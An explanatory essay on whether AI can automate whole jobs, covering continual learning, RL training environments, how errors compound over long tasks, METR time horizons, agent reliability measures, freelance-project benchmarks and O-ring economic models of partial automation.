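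In a June essay, Patel (2025) compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, they leave and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play from scratch. He argued that no set of notes would ever be good enough to teach someone to play this way. He had spent over 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast and rated them five out of ten at tasks such as picking clips from a transcript. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed what worked and got better.

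The ARC-AGI-3 games offer a small test of Patel's complaint about notes. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on them with only its own notes than when software also kept its hidden reasoning, so he is right that notes lose a lot. But the improvement came from keeping more of the model's reasoning, without changing its weights. Each game is also very short compared with the months that his editors needed.

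The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* builds on this kind of remedy. It suggests that longer contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation might together work as if the model were learning on the job. Amodei takes a similar view. Models can already read about a million tokens at once, and he estimates that a person would need days or weeks to read that much. But Patel repeated in August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, that AIs that can only pass written files from one session to the next will not do whole jobs as competently as people.

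Attempts to let a model's weights keep changing are at an early stage. Google's Titans, from December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a frozen main model, and the module updates its own weights when something unexpected happens. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, combines layers that change immediately with layers that hold steady. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on a number of benchmarks. But HOPE has between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, roughly a thousandth of the estimated number in Gemini 3 Pro. Google also tested how well it kept old knowledge, not whether it could learn new skills in a realistic setting. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just made the model forget a little less. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz,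 doubted that it would be enough.

Others are more confident. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. His new company, Oak Lab, aims to build a model with a trillion weights that never stops learning, but has not yet done so. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. In August, Patel still described continual learning as not yet working.

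### The case for buying out the gaps

If each gap has its own cause and can be closed for a price, then closing them all takes only money and time. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic made a stark version of this argument on Patel's podcast in 2025. He said that even if AI progress stopped and models had no general intelligence, collecting data on each white-collar task would be so valuable and so easy that he would expect AI to automate those tasks within five years.

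Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025, sells simulated workplaces in which models can practise. Its stated aim is "the full automation of the economy". The simulations are meant to include the awkward parts of jobs, such as coordinating with others, handling interruptions, and completing long tasks with no clear standard of success. The founders think most of the value of AI will come from doing ordinary work rather than from scientific genius.

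Wei's argument suggests why this could work. People can make a task quicker to check by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* proposes to do this at scale with "replication training", in which a model has to reproduce existing software, with the original as the answer key. But some qualities are hard to check this way. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* mentions whether code will be easy to maintain and whether an early decision will prove impossible to reverse. The company admits that without a way to grade these, nobody can know whether an AI is an independent engineer or a tool that saves engineers time.

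Some evidence suggests that training after pretraining improves models a great deal. Kourabi and the industry analyst Dylan Patel report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, the large gains between those models came from later training, mostly RL. However, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2025 from OpenAI's published charts that RL would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain as large as one GPT generation. The large gains of 2026 fit poorly with that estimate, though outsiders can't tell how much of them came from RL.

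The bigger question is whether there are too many gaps to close one at a time. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at dinner with the biologist said that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for this task. Patel thinks this misses the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist has a hundred other such judgements to make that day.

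To illustrate this disagreement with invented numbers, suppose a training environment costs \$200,000 to build and an hour of skilled work costs \$60. If one laboratory spends 100 hours a year on its slides, the environment saves \$6,000 a year and takes 33 years to pay for itself. If a million office workers each spend two hours a year on the same expense form, an environment for that form saves \$120 million a year and pays for itself in less than a day. So paying to close gaps works very well for skills that many employers share and badly for skills specific to one workplace.

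Patel agrees that it makes sense to train a model once to use browsers and terminals and then share the skill across every copy. But he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. The other side can reply that environments are getting cheaper. If AI helped to build the one for the slides and its cost dropped to \$2,000, it would pay for itself in four months. According to the forum comment *I think I agree with this?*, one of the main unknowns is how much this work will cost as AI takes over parts of it.

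### The case for one missing faculty

Sutskever thinks the gaps have a common source, which is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He asks Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both he and Patel expect the second student to have the better career. He says today's models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

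Sutskever suggests that people may have a better method of learning than models do. He accepts that evolution explains why people learn vision, hearing and movement so quickly, and recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having seen little of the world. But our ancestors did no mathematics and wrote no code, so evolution can't have prepared us for those in the same way, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than models need. He says he has opinions about what the better method is, but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them in detail.

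Companies are paying to teach models how to use Excel and navigate websites. Patel argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job the way people do, and that if they aren't, human-level AI is not close. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares spending on expert-written examples to the expert systems of earlier decades, when companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into rules.

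This is a good argument against anyone who expects a human-like learner next year, but it is weaker evidence of what companies believe. A company might teach its model Excel because customers will pay for that now, and use the revenue to look for something better. Amodei also rejects the premise. He says RL environments aren't meant to cover every skill, just as pretraining isn't meant to cover every sentence.

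People often blame businesses for adopting AI slowly, but those who think AI is missing a faculty tend to doubt that explanation. Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, asking how skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to "integrate into the economy immediately". Byrnes says a truly general AI could do whatever they do. Amodei replies that however good a new tool is, a large company has to get it past its lawyers and security staff and then explain it to thousands of developers. Both can be right about different firms, but since companies hire strangers all the time, Byrnes's comparison does show that some of the delay comes from what AI lacks.

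A reply under Patel's June essay argues that models learn less efficiently than people but aren't missing any fundamental ability. People on the job notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. A model could do the same with RL, though it would currently do worse because it judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each attempt. Both are improving. The reply adds that if AI could learn as well as people with the same computation as a brain, it would far exceed human ability almost at once, because the largest training runs would soon use about 3,000 times the computation of a human lifetime. It therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people.

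### How far training carries over

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because some people who build or sell training environments are also counting on generalisation. Bricken's version doesn't require any, since developers would collect data on every task, but Amodei's and Mechanize's versions depend on it heavily. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), Mechanize predicts that training on thousands of varied environments will yield "task-agnostic abilities" that let a model adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. One reader on the forum Hacker News called this a great hypothesis to test but didn't consider the result certain.

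Amodei's evidence is the history of pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned mostly from fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did little to improve it on other kinds of text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from across the web, and the model began to do things nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the data, though not very well. He thinks RL is now following the same path, from contest mathematics to code to many other tasks, and says Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that are easy to check to ones that aren't. He gave no figures. He also told Patel that any basic doubt he has about the next ten years concerns work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

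Karpathy is less optimistic about how far the benefits of training spread. In his review of 2025, which hsu.cy (2025) reposted, he writes that models "spike" in ability near domains where answers can be checked. On this account, training carries over only to neighbouring tasks.

Public evidence doesn't settle whether skills spread to neighbouring tasks or gaps have to be closed one at a time. In a betting-game experiment by Shadarevian and colleagues, stronger models' results varied much less between similar games, as one would expect if skills were spreading. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 seems to be stronger evidence of spreading, since each game has rules the player has never seen, but developers knew the general format and could build practice games like it. On the other hand, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents had not made its models exceptional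 at advanced mathematics, although work in both fields rewards careful reasoning and is easy to check.

A cleaner test would train three copies of one pretrained model, on ten, a hundred and a thousand environments respectively. It would then test them all on work unlike anything in the environments, such as the tax cases, and hide the scoring from the people who built the training. If scores on that work rose with the number of environments, training on more of them would be producing general skill. If only neighbouring tasks improved, developers would have to keep paying to train models for each new area. The companies that can afford to run this test on a leading model say very little about what they train on, as the forum comment on data progress points out, so outsiders can't work out the answer from released models either.

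### Enough skills, or a mind that can learn any job

If the gaps are separate and cheap enough to close, AI can matter a great deal to the economy without human-like generality. Amodei thinks existing methods are enough for trillions of dollars of revenue, with or without continual learning, and that there is a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. In June 2025, Patel expected much less. He thought that if progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more data, because AI could do many subtasks passably but couldn't act as an employee. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

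Neither figure is much use for predicting lasting growth, which depends on what happens after the first wave of tasks. New products, rules and software keep creating new work, and a system that needs training on each new task will always lag behind. People would do the new work in the meantime, and the gains would continue only as fast as developers could extend the training. If broad training does produce general skill, that delay would shrink as models improved, even if they never learned the way people do.

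A system that learned on the job would remove most of the delay. Sutskever thinks people misunderstand general intelligence, because no human can do every job either. He imagines a system like a superintelligent 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Unlike human apprentices, copies of the system could pool what they learned, so that in Patel's words one AI would be "learning how to do every single job in the world". Patel therefore expects modest effects in the next few years and enormous ones once AI can learn on the job. Sutskever thinks very rapid growth is possible then, but won't guess how rapid, because the world is large and its parts move at different speeds.

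Cost might also slow the spread. One set of weights currently serves thousands of users at once, which keeps the price down. If every customer's copy learned different things, each would need its own weights. Patel calculates that a set of weights for a model like DeepSeek V3 is fully efficient only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at the same time, and that a single user running a private copy might pay over 100 times as much for computing. A bank with enough staff and agents could keep its copy busy, but a small accountancy firm could not, even though it has just as many habits and clients for an AI to learn about.

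## How errors add up over a long piece of work

A system with every skill that a project needs can still fail to finish it, because it has to use those skills many times without a fatal mistake. Suppose that a task has $n$ steps and that a model gets each one right with probability $p$. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that a mistake on one doesn't change the odds on any other, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting the first two steps right is $p \times p$, and the chance of getting all of them right is

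$$P = p^n$$

| Chance of success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |

A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would finish a 20-step task correctly only about one time in three. To finish correctly nine times in ten, it would have to get each step right 99.5 percent of the time. The same calculation gives the chance that an AI chain comes out right, meaning a run of consecutive steps that AI does and a person checks only at the end.

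### What a check and a second try are worth

People make mistakes on individual steps too, and offices cope because someone usually notices. Suppose that a checker (a colleague, a test program or another model) looks at every step, catches a share $c$ of the mistakes and never rejects good work. The model gets one more try at any step the checker rejects. A step then succeeds either at once or after a mistake that the checker catches and the model fixes. With 95 percent success per step and a checker that catches 90 percent of mistakes, this gives

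$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p = 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.993$$

Over 20 steps, the chance of success rises from 36 percent to about 86 percent.

About 0.7 percent of steps still go wrong, and roughly two thirds of those are mistakes that the checker missed. More tries therefore help less than a better checker. With unlimited tries and the same checker, the 20-step task would succeed 90 percent of the time. With a single retry and a checker that caught everything, it would succeed 95 percent of the time. (A human checker's time may of course cost more than the improvement is worth.)

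### Where the formula stops working

Mistakes often share a cause. Suppose a model misreads one client brief in 20 and gets every step of that project wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other 19. It gets 95 percent of steps right, but it completes 95 percent of projects correctly instead of 36 percent. Shared causes make a long task more likely to succeed than the formula suggests, but they make a second try less useful, because a model that misread the brief once will probably misread it again.

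The formula also treats every mistake as fatal. A programmer who breaks a program can go back to the last working version, but someone who pays the wrong supplier may not get the money back. An agent (a model that uses software tools to work through many steps) can therefore make many mistakes and still finish a task if it notices them in time and can undo them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed. Agents still struggled without clear feedback on whether they were on the right track, or when they had to look for information.

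Real steps are also not equally hard. Suppose a model gets 19 steps right 99.9 percent of the time and the last one only half the time. Putting its average of 97.4 percent per step into the formula gives a 59 percent chance of finishing, but the true chance is 49 percent. Using the average always overstates the chance of finishing when some steps are less reliable than others, so of two systems with the same average, the more uneven one finishes fewer long tasks. However, the uneven system's problem is easier to fix. If a person took over the one bad step and did it as reliably as the model does the others, the whole task would succeed 98 percent of the time.

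### How long a task AI can finish

Few real tasks come with a list of steps and a success rate for each. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the problem by using the time a skilled person needs as a measure of how long a task is. Its method has four steps:

1. METR pays experienced professionals to do each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person distorts less.
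2. It runs the agent on every task, normally six times, and a program scores each attempt.
3. It fits a curve for the chance of success $S$ on a task that takes a person time $t$:
$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$
Here $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. It reads off the *time horizon*, the task length at which the curve gives a chosen success rate. As METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions, the horizon for a success rate $p$ is $h(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$.

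The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

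Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Both horizons had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, models would reach 80 percent reliability on tasks of a given length roughly 14 to 18 months after reaching 50 percent.

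The pace has since picked up. In January 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023. By May the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or longer.

On 20 November METR published an update with much longer tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles about every 3.6 months.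 At that rate, models would go from 50 to 80 percent success on a task in seven to nine months, if the gap in task length between the two success rates has stayed the same.

The models did worse on work that is hard to score automatically, which the update also covered. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

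### How far to trust a horizon

METR gives reasons not to infer directly from a time horizon which jobs AI can do. Its tasks have clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular workplace, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project might be much faster. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

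The horizons are also less exact than the trend. METR treated the human times as precisely known. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked those times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. A doubling also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

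The most serious challenge comes from records of real use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for AI use inside their own companies with those METR's scale would predict for the same models. At 80 percent success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the predictions from Epoch AI's general index because METR had not measured all the models, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to complete, and those would count as failures however short they were. Even so, only a very large error could explain a factor of 30. A firm that takes a horizon of "one working week" to mean it can hand over week-long jobs without supervision is likely to be disappointed.

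### Do agents have a half-life?

The formula for independent steps suggests a simpler curve than METR's. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need, then its success halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this reading of METR's first results:

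$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

$T$ is the 50 percent horizon, and it works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The formula explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't just repeat the process to produce two days' work. If it has a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25 percent chance of completing two.

A constant error rate can also be tested against METR's data, because it implies that an 80 percent horizon should be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ times the 50 percent one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The human results did not fit so well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and at a constant error rate their success would fall to 6 percent at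 12 hours, but it was still above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the graph might be mixing people of different ability.

Within a year he had changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^{k}}$$

If $k$ is 1, this is Ord's half-life. If $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls with time, so an agent that has survived the first part of a task is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that this had convinced him that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

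The difference is large at the reliability that most employers want. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours, the two versions give:

| | Constant failure rate ($k = 1$) | Falling failure rate ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% horizon | 91 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Chance of finishing a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

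With a falling failure rate, the agent is better at very long tasks than its half-life suggests and worse at short ones. But the far ends of these curves are unreliable. Taken literally, the human value of 0.37 would mean that people reach 99 percent success only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99 percent horizon only a twentieth as long. Hamilton estimates that telling the two apart at very high success rates could take more than 10,000 tasks. METR gives a similar reason for not publishing 99 percent horizons.

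The curve also doesn't necessarily show what happens during a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. For example, a hypothetical agent might have a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the other half, which are harder for it. It would complete 72 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of ten-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that gave 72 percent at one hour would give less than 4 percent at ten. Nearly all the agent's successes on long tasks would come from the half it is better at, but anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that its failure rate fell as it worked.

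Running the same task repeatedly can help separate the two explanations. In Zhao's model, if an agent fails at a constant rate, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If succeeding twice is easier than that, the failure rate rises during the task. Zhao found a rising rate, the opposite of Hamilton's finding, for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, which end in November 2025. But in METR's newer data the result held for only three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way, and it disappeared for all ten strong models when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people. A rising rate might also mean only that the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time people need for them.

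The half-life predicts an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR reported 25. However, METR's fit then included a penalty term by mistake, and Zhao's separate fit to GPT-5 implies an 80 percent horizon 0.29 times the 50 percent one, close to Ord's 0.32. The half-life is still a usable rule of thumb for success rates between roughly 20 and 80 percent. It is a poor guide to how often an agent will fail at short, routine work, which is what employers would most like to know. The newest models in the published tests are also well behind those of autumn 2026.

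### Consistency as a separate measure

A success rate of 50 percent can describe an agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks, or one that succeeds half the time on all of them. In METR's data on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest. According to Zhao's summary, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the attempts were independent.

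If a model always fails at a task, a checker who sends the work back gets another failure, but the check still reveals the mistake so that a person can take over. If results vary, a second try takes little effort and is effective, but one success doesn't prove that the next attempt will work. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, whose work Zhao also summarises, found that for a model to have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row, a task had to be about 2.3 times shorter than for an even chance of succeeding once.

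Average accuracy hides these differences. In early 2026 Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed to measure reliability separately, under four headings:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. For a task on which the agent succeeds with frequency $\hat{p}$, the score is $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64.
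- *Robustness* is how much accuracy survives when something goes wrong, such as a tool that stops responding. One of the scores divides accuracy with such faults by accuracy without them.
- *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. One score is the chance that it was more confident on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure.
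- *Safety* is how much harm the agent's failures do and how often it breaks rules.

An agent that fails every time can get a perfect consistency score, so consistency is only meaningful alongside accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the finding may not hold for the strongest current ones.

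For long tasks, predictability may be the most valuable of the four. An agent that gets 95 percent of steps right and can flag the other 5 percent could ask for help on one step in 20 and finish nearly everything. An agent that is equally confident about every step needs someone to check all 20. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, adds that agents which act on the outside world also need tests of how well they recover. An average gives every failure the same weight, but according to the review, most of these agents' failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

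### Whole freelance projects

Most of this evidence comes from tasks designed as tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, in fields such as product design, architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11 hours, and the average was about 29. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. It comes close to measuring end-to-end automation of a project, although the evaluators, not the agent, decide what is fit to send.

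In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored around 21 percent.

The formula for independent steps helps explain such a jump. If every project consisted of 20 equally hard steps, a score of 2.5 percent would require 83 percent success per step, and 41.3 percent would require 96 percent. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump when the measure counts only finished projects. Raising the score from 41.3 to 90 percent would require 99.5 percent success per step, which means cutting the error rate per step to about an eighth.

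When AI agents failed at real projects in 2025, evaluators noted poor quality in about 46 percent of the failures they examined, incomplete work in 36 percent, corrupt or unusable files in 18 percent, and inconsistencies between files in 15 percent. (A project could have more than one fault.) One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house changed its appearance from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, images, report writing and simple interactive charts.

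Checking the work and trying again should fix broken files and missing parts, since anyone can open a file or time a video. Poor quality is harder to fix this way. If a model can't tell that its drawing looks childish, it won't catch the problem by checking its own work, and its next attempt will probably look much the same. The retry calculation treats the checker's skill as separate from the worker's, but a model with uneven skills is likely to be worst at checking the work it does worst. This would hurt design and video projects most, since many of the remaining failures on easy tasks in other tests are visual.

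The 2025 breakdown may not describe the 58.7 percent of projects that Fable 5.2 still failed. A firm deciding which work to give the model would also want to know whether it fails the same projects every time. If it does, the firm can learn which kinds of project to keep for people and check the rest less closely. If success varies from one attempt to the next, someone has to check every delivery, including the 41 percent that are good.

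## What happens to a job when AI can do all but one part of it

A client accepts or rejects a freelance project as a whole, but an employer can give some of a worker's tasks to a machine and leave the rest with the worker. In May 2026 Dario Amodei suggested that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10 percent and become far more productive. The Toronto economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, agrees that this could happen to a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. But he points out that there might instead be less legal work to do and fewer lawyers needed.

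### Jobs in which qualities multiply

Economists often estimate AI's effect on a job by counting the tasks that AI could do or speed up, a measure they call the job's *exposure*. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas cites the best-known estimate, made in 2023, that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected. That study counts a task as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Exposure is not a forecast of job losses, though people often read it as one. Adding up exposed tasks also assumes that automating one makes no difference to the others.

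In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which that assumption fails badly. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *O-ring production*, output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks:

$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

The qualities of the tasks multiply, just as the probabilities of success multiply in a long chain of steps, so improving one task is worth more when the others are done well. Kremer used this to explain why the best workers end up at the same firms. If four workers with qualities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 make two products that need two workers each, pairing like with like gives a total output of $0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06$, while mixed pairs give $0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90$.

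In Empiricrafting's *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin give O-ring reasoning about 80 percent of the weight for an individual worker but only 20 to 30 percent for a whole economy, where there are more ways around a weak link.

### The focus effect

By 2015 the economist David Autor had applied Kremer's idea to automation. He argued, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, turned this into a model of a single job:

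1. A worker has $h$ hours to divide among $n$ tasks. Spending $h_s$ hours on a task gives it quality $a h_s$, where $a$ is the worker's productivity.
2. The qualities multiply, so the worker does best to split the time evenly. (Four hours on two tasks give $2 \times 2 = 4$ if split evenly and $1 \times 3 = 3$ if not.) Output is $(ah/n)^n$.
3. The firm automates $k$ of the tasks, and a machine does each of them with quality $\theta$. The worker now divides all $h$ hours among the other $n-k$ tasks, so output is $\theta^k \left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$.

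Automation raises output if the expression in step 3 is larger than the one in step 2. Dividing both by $\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$ leaves

$$\theta^k > \left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{n-k}$$

and taking the $k$th root gives the condition

$$\theta > \frac{ah}{n}\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

The first factor, $ah/n$, is the quality the worker reached on each task before automation. The second factor is below 1 as long as the worker keeps at least one task. The machine can therefore raise output even if it does its tasks worse than the worker did, because the worker has more time for the remaining tasks. The gain from this extra time is called the *focus effect*.

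The table gives the results for a worker with four tasks, four hours and $a = 1$.

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | $\theta$ must exceed | Output at $\theta = 0.8$ | Output at $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.42 | 1.90 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.56 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.63 | 2.05 | 4 |
| 4 | | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |

With two tasks automated, output stays at 1 if the machine is half as good as the worker and rises to 2.56 if it is 80 percent as good. Giving the better machine a third task would reduce output below 2.56, because a worker with two hours for a task does it much better than the machine.

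In the model, firms also tend to automate several tasks at once. At $\theta = 1$, the first automated task adds 1.37 to output and the second adds 1.63. If a machine costs 1.45 per task to rent, automating one task loses money, but automating two makes a profit. At that rent, a firm would automate nothing at $\theta = 0.98$ and two tasks at $\theta = 0.99$. So if firms in an industry aren't using AI, that is only weak evidence that AI is far from being useful there.

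Pay can rise even when a machine does half of the job. At $\theta = 0.8$ and a rent of 0.3 per task, automating two tasks leaves $2.56 - 0.6 = 1.96$ for the firm and the worker to share, up from 1 before automation. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate job losses when the tasks in a job depend on one another.

### What the freed time is worth

Assuming that twice the time gives twice the quality is optimistic. A lawyer who spends eight hours on a clause instead of one doesn't make it eight times as good. If quality rises only with the square root of time, automating two tasks at $\theta = 0.8$ lifts output to 1.28 instead of 2.56, and the machine has to reach 0.71 instead of 0.5 to break even. The gain also depends on time being what limits the worker. Benzell objects that ability can't be reallocated the way time can, since if basketball stopped rewarding height, he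 couldn't turn his tallness into agility.

*Automation Enables Specialization* provides some direct evidence for the focus effect. It describes a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan the shopping and then collect payment. The researchers rotated them between this job and one in which they only scanned. Cashiers scanned more than 10 percent faster when they only scanned, and neither practice nor differences between customers explained the gain. But the gain was modest and the task simple, so this is weak evidence about lawyers or doctors.

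Automating part of a job may save no time if doing that part taught the worker something useful for the rest. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes an example from the economist Philip Trammell. A programmer spends four hours a day writing code and four debugging it, and then AI takes over the writing. People find bugs faster in code they wrote themselves. If the programmer is half as productive at debugging the AI's code, the debugging takes eight hours and AI saves no time.

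Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* models clusters of tasks, called *workflows*, in which doing one task makes a worker better at the others. In the model, automating the first few tasks in a workflow adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because workers no longer need the practice. Automation on a larger scale adds even more if machines also learn by doing and can cover a wider range of tasks than any one person.

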